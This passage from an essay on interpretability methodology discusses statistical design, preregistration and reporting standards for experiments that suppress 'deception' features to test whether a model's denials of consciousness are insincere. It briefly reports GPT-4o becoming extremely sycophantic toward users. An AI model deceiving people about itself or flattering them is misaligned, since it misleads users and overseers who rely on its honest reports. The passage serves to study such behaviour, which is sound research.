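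Suppose the true contrast varies between features with a standard deviation of 20 points, rates are near 50%, and each feature has its own four cells. The margins for the average contrast are then:

| Features | Trials per cell | Margin for these features only | Margin for features of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | ±12 | ±30 |
| 5 | 500 | ±4 | ±25 |
| 50 | 50 | ±4 | ±7 |

The last two rows require the same number of outputs. For a claim about a kind of feature, nearly all of the benefit comes from testing more features.

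Prompts raise the same difficulty. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster. In one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. By that standard, ten rewordings of one self-referential prompt count as a single prompt, so the 20 prompts have to differ in more than wording. The researcher should spread the 50 trials over all ten test prompts and resample whole prompts when calculating intervals. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such analyses, reports that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

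For the main comparison, the researcher computes $I$ for each feature and compares the average for the real features with the average for the random ones, counting each feature once. The unsteered rates are the same in both groups, so they cancel out of the difference between the averages. The researcher still needs them to see whether suppression moved the model away from its normal answers.

### Cost and what to cut

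A study with three methods, five features per method, three strengths (suppression, none and amplification), three question types and 50 trials per condition produces 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 50 = 6,750 outputs. Adding an equal number of random features doubles this to 13,500. At ten seconds per output, generating them all takes about 38 hours on one machine, not counting feature selection or human labelling.

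A third of these outputs are redundant because the unsteered condition is the same for every feature. Running it once, with 400 trials per question type, reduces the total to 10,200.

A researcher with less time should cut amplification next, since the hypothesis is about suppression, and can also drop the third selection method. Label search has to stay because it reproduces the original claim, and attribution should stay because it is the best of the three at finding causes. After that, it is better to cut trials than features. With suppression only and 20 trials per question type, ten real features and 19 random ones require 1,740 outputs. An unsteered condition adds 300, which brings the total to about 15% of the original 13,500. Under the same assumptions as in the table above, the margin for the main comparison grows only from about 17 points to 20. A single feature can also reach a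 rank-based p-value of 0.05 with 19 random features, but not with 15.

Researchers who need to shrink the study should cut the random features and the absurd questions last. Running fewer trials makes the result less precise, but without these controls even a very precise result has several possible explanations. Researchers can drop the factual questions only if they make no claims about honesty. Keeping exploration prompts separate from test prompts takes almost no extra work, so there is no reason to skip it.

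### Four possible results

| Result on the test prompts | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Suppression raises consciousness claims more than the controls predict, and most answers to the factual questions become true. Random features do neither. | These features affect honesty where it can be checked. This supports the idea that the denials are insincere, without establishing it. |
| Consciousness claims rise more than the controls predict, but the model keeps lying about facts. | The features affect what the model says about consciousness. There is no support for an effect on honesty. |
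| Consciousness claims rise no more than answers to the absurd questions, or random features raise them as much. | The effect is not specific. It is no evidence about consciousness claims or deception. |
| Features found by attribution raise the claims, but those found by label do not. | Some features control the answer, but the "deception" labels did not identify them. The researcher has to work out what they represent from new texts. |

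None of these results is direct evidence about whether the model is conscious, and even the first does not settle whether the model has any information about its own experiences.

The second result could also arise if the features affect a model's deception about itself but not the lies it is instructed to tell. Testing models that deny having planted behaviours would help to settle this, but it would require running a second set of models.

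### Preregistration

Preregistering a study means publishing its hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Michelle Vaccaro (2026) argues that preregistration matters even more for experiments on AI systems than for experiments on people, because testing another version takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can try many and report one.

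Vaccaro demonstrates the danger with anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen. She ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, varying the model, system prompt, question content and treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. Some of the spread may be real, since models could well differ in how they respond to anchors. Even so, a researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

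In her template, researchers report the exact model version, the full prompts, the judge's version and instructions, the rules for excluding answers, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. For a feature study, they would also have to report the dictionary, the selection rule, the steering strengths and how they drew random features.

Psychology offers some evidence that preregistration works. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered experiments had smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but researchers who preregister may also be testing riskier ideas.

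Several interpretability papers from 2026 already work this way. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. It also named seven results in advance that would count as refutations, and reports that two of them occurred. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as preregistered, exploratory, or based on a rule set after the data were collected but before the result was known. In one preregistered test, the gain was 6.4 points but the plan required 8.25, and the paper records the outcome as unclear.

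A dated plan doesn't prove that the researcher hadn't already run the experiment. An earlier run would be hard to hide in a study with human participants, but a researcher can privately run an experiment on a language model in an afternoon. One safeguard is to have someone else write the test prompts after the plan is public.

### The dispute over standards

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that interpretability still lacks standardized evaluation and established reporting practices. Two proposals from the same year are meant to supply them.

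Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) pair common mistakes with checks in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. For sparse features, they recommend measuring how often the feature misses its concept. To address cherry-picking, they recommend evaluating random or full samples and reporting negative cases. They also tried a checklist in which a language model marks whether a written explanation of a circuit contains evidence on each of ten points, and a toy example passed eight.

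Such a checklist can confirm that a paper describes a random control, but not that the control was adequate, so a study that drew its "random" features from a list of deception features could pass. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents a system that checks the code as well as the text, and applies it to 30 pieces of interpretability research produced by people and AI agents.

Lin and Liu (2026) say in *Position* that every paper that makes a causal claim should list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what follows if they fail. They point out that changing behaviour by steering a feature shows that the feature matters causally, but not that it is a basic unit of the model. In the redesigned experiment, one assumption to list would be that negative steering removes deception without adding anything else. Ablation would test this assumption.

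Their evidence that papers neglect this is weaker than it looks. They report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, which could not contain such a section. In a smaller audit, they searched the main texts of ten papers they had picked themselves and again found none.

Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge. The usual objections to standards are that the field is too young, that it changes too fast, and that rules discourage new ideas. Lan and colleagues partly agree, as they think free-form work was right for a new field, but they argue that steering and similar methods have lasted long enough to deserve some standards.

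Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, puts more weight on freedom. He wants the field to carry on in "the same sort of creative, chaotic way", with careful theory alongside wild experiments. But he also sees problems, and notes that when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it through training and the system prompt, with no known use of circuits or features. His remedies are deeper theory, analyses of things people care about, practical improvements to models and less dependence on AI safety, and they don't include reporting rules.

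Practical improvements can replace some formal standards. If suppressing a feature makes a model flatter people less on new prompts and does no other harm, it hardly matters how the researcher found or labeled the feature. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define what counts as steering well, but that is feasible for flattery. The case for strict tests is strongest when researchers ask whether a model's denial of consciousness is sincere, because the answer doesn't make any product better or worse, and the evidence has to come entirely from the design of the study.

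The redesigned experiment's rules apply only once the researcher starts using the test prompts. Before that, the researcher can look for features in any way, and a surprising observation on the exploration prompts is worth publishing as long as the paper labels it as exploratory.

Preregistration would have fixed only some of the weaknesses in Berg and colleagues' experiment. A public plan would have recorded how they chose their features and how many they tried. It would have included random features only if someone had thought of them, and it could not have made the labels accurate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction between errors that standard statistical practice can reduce and cases where several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. The second problem is more serious here, so a researcher who could do only one would learn more from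 using random features and factual questions than from registering a plan without them.
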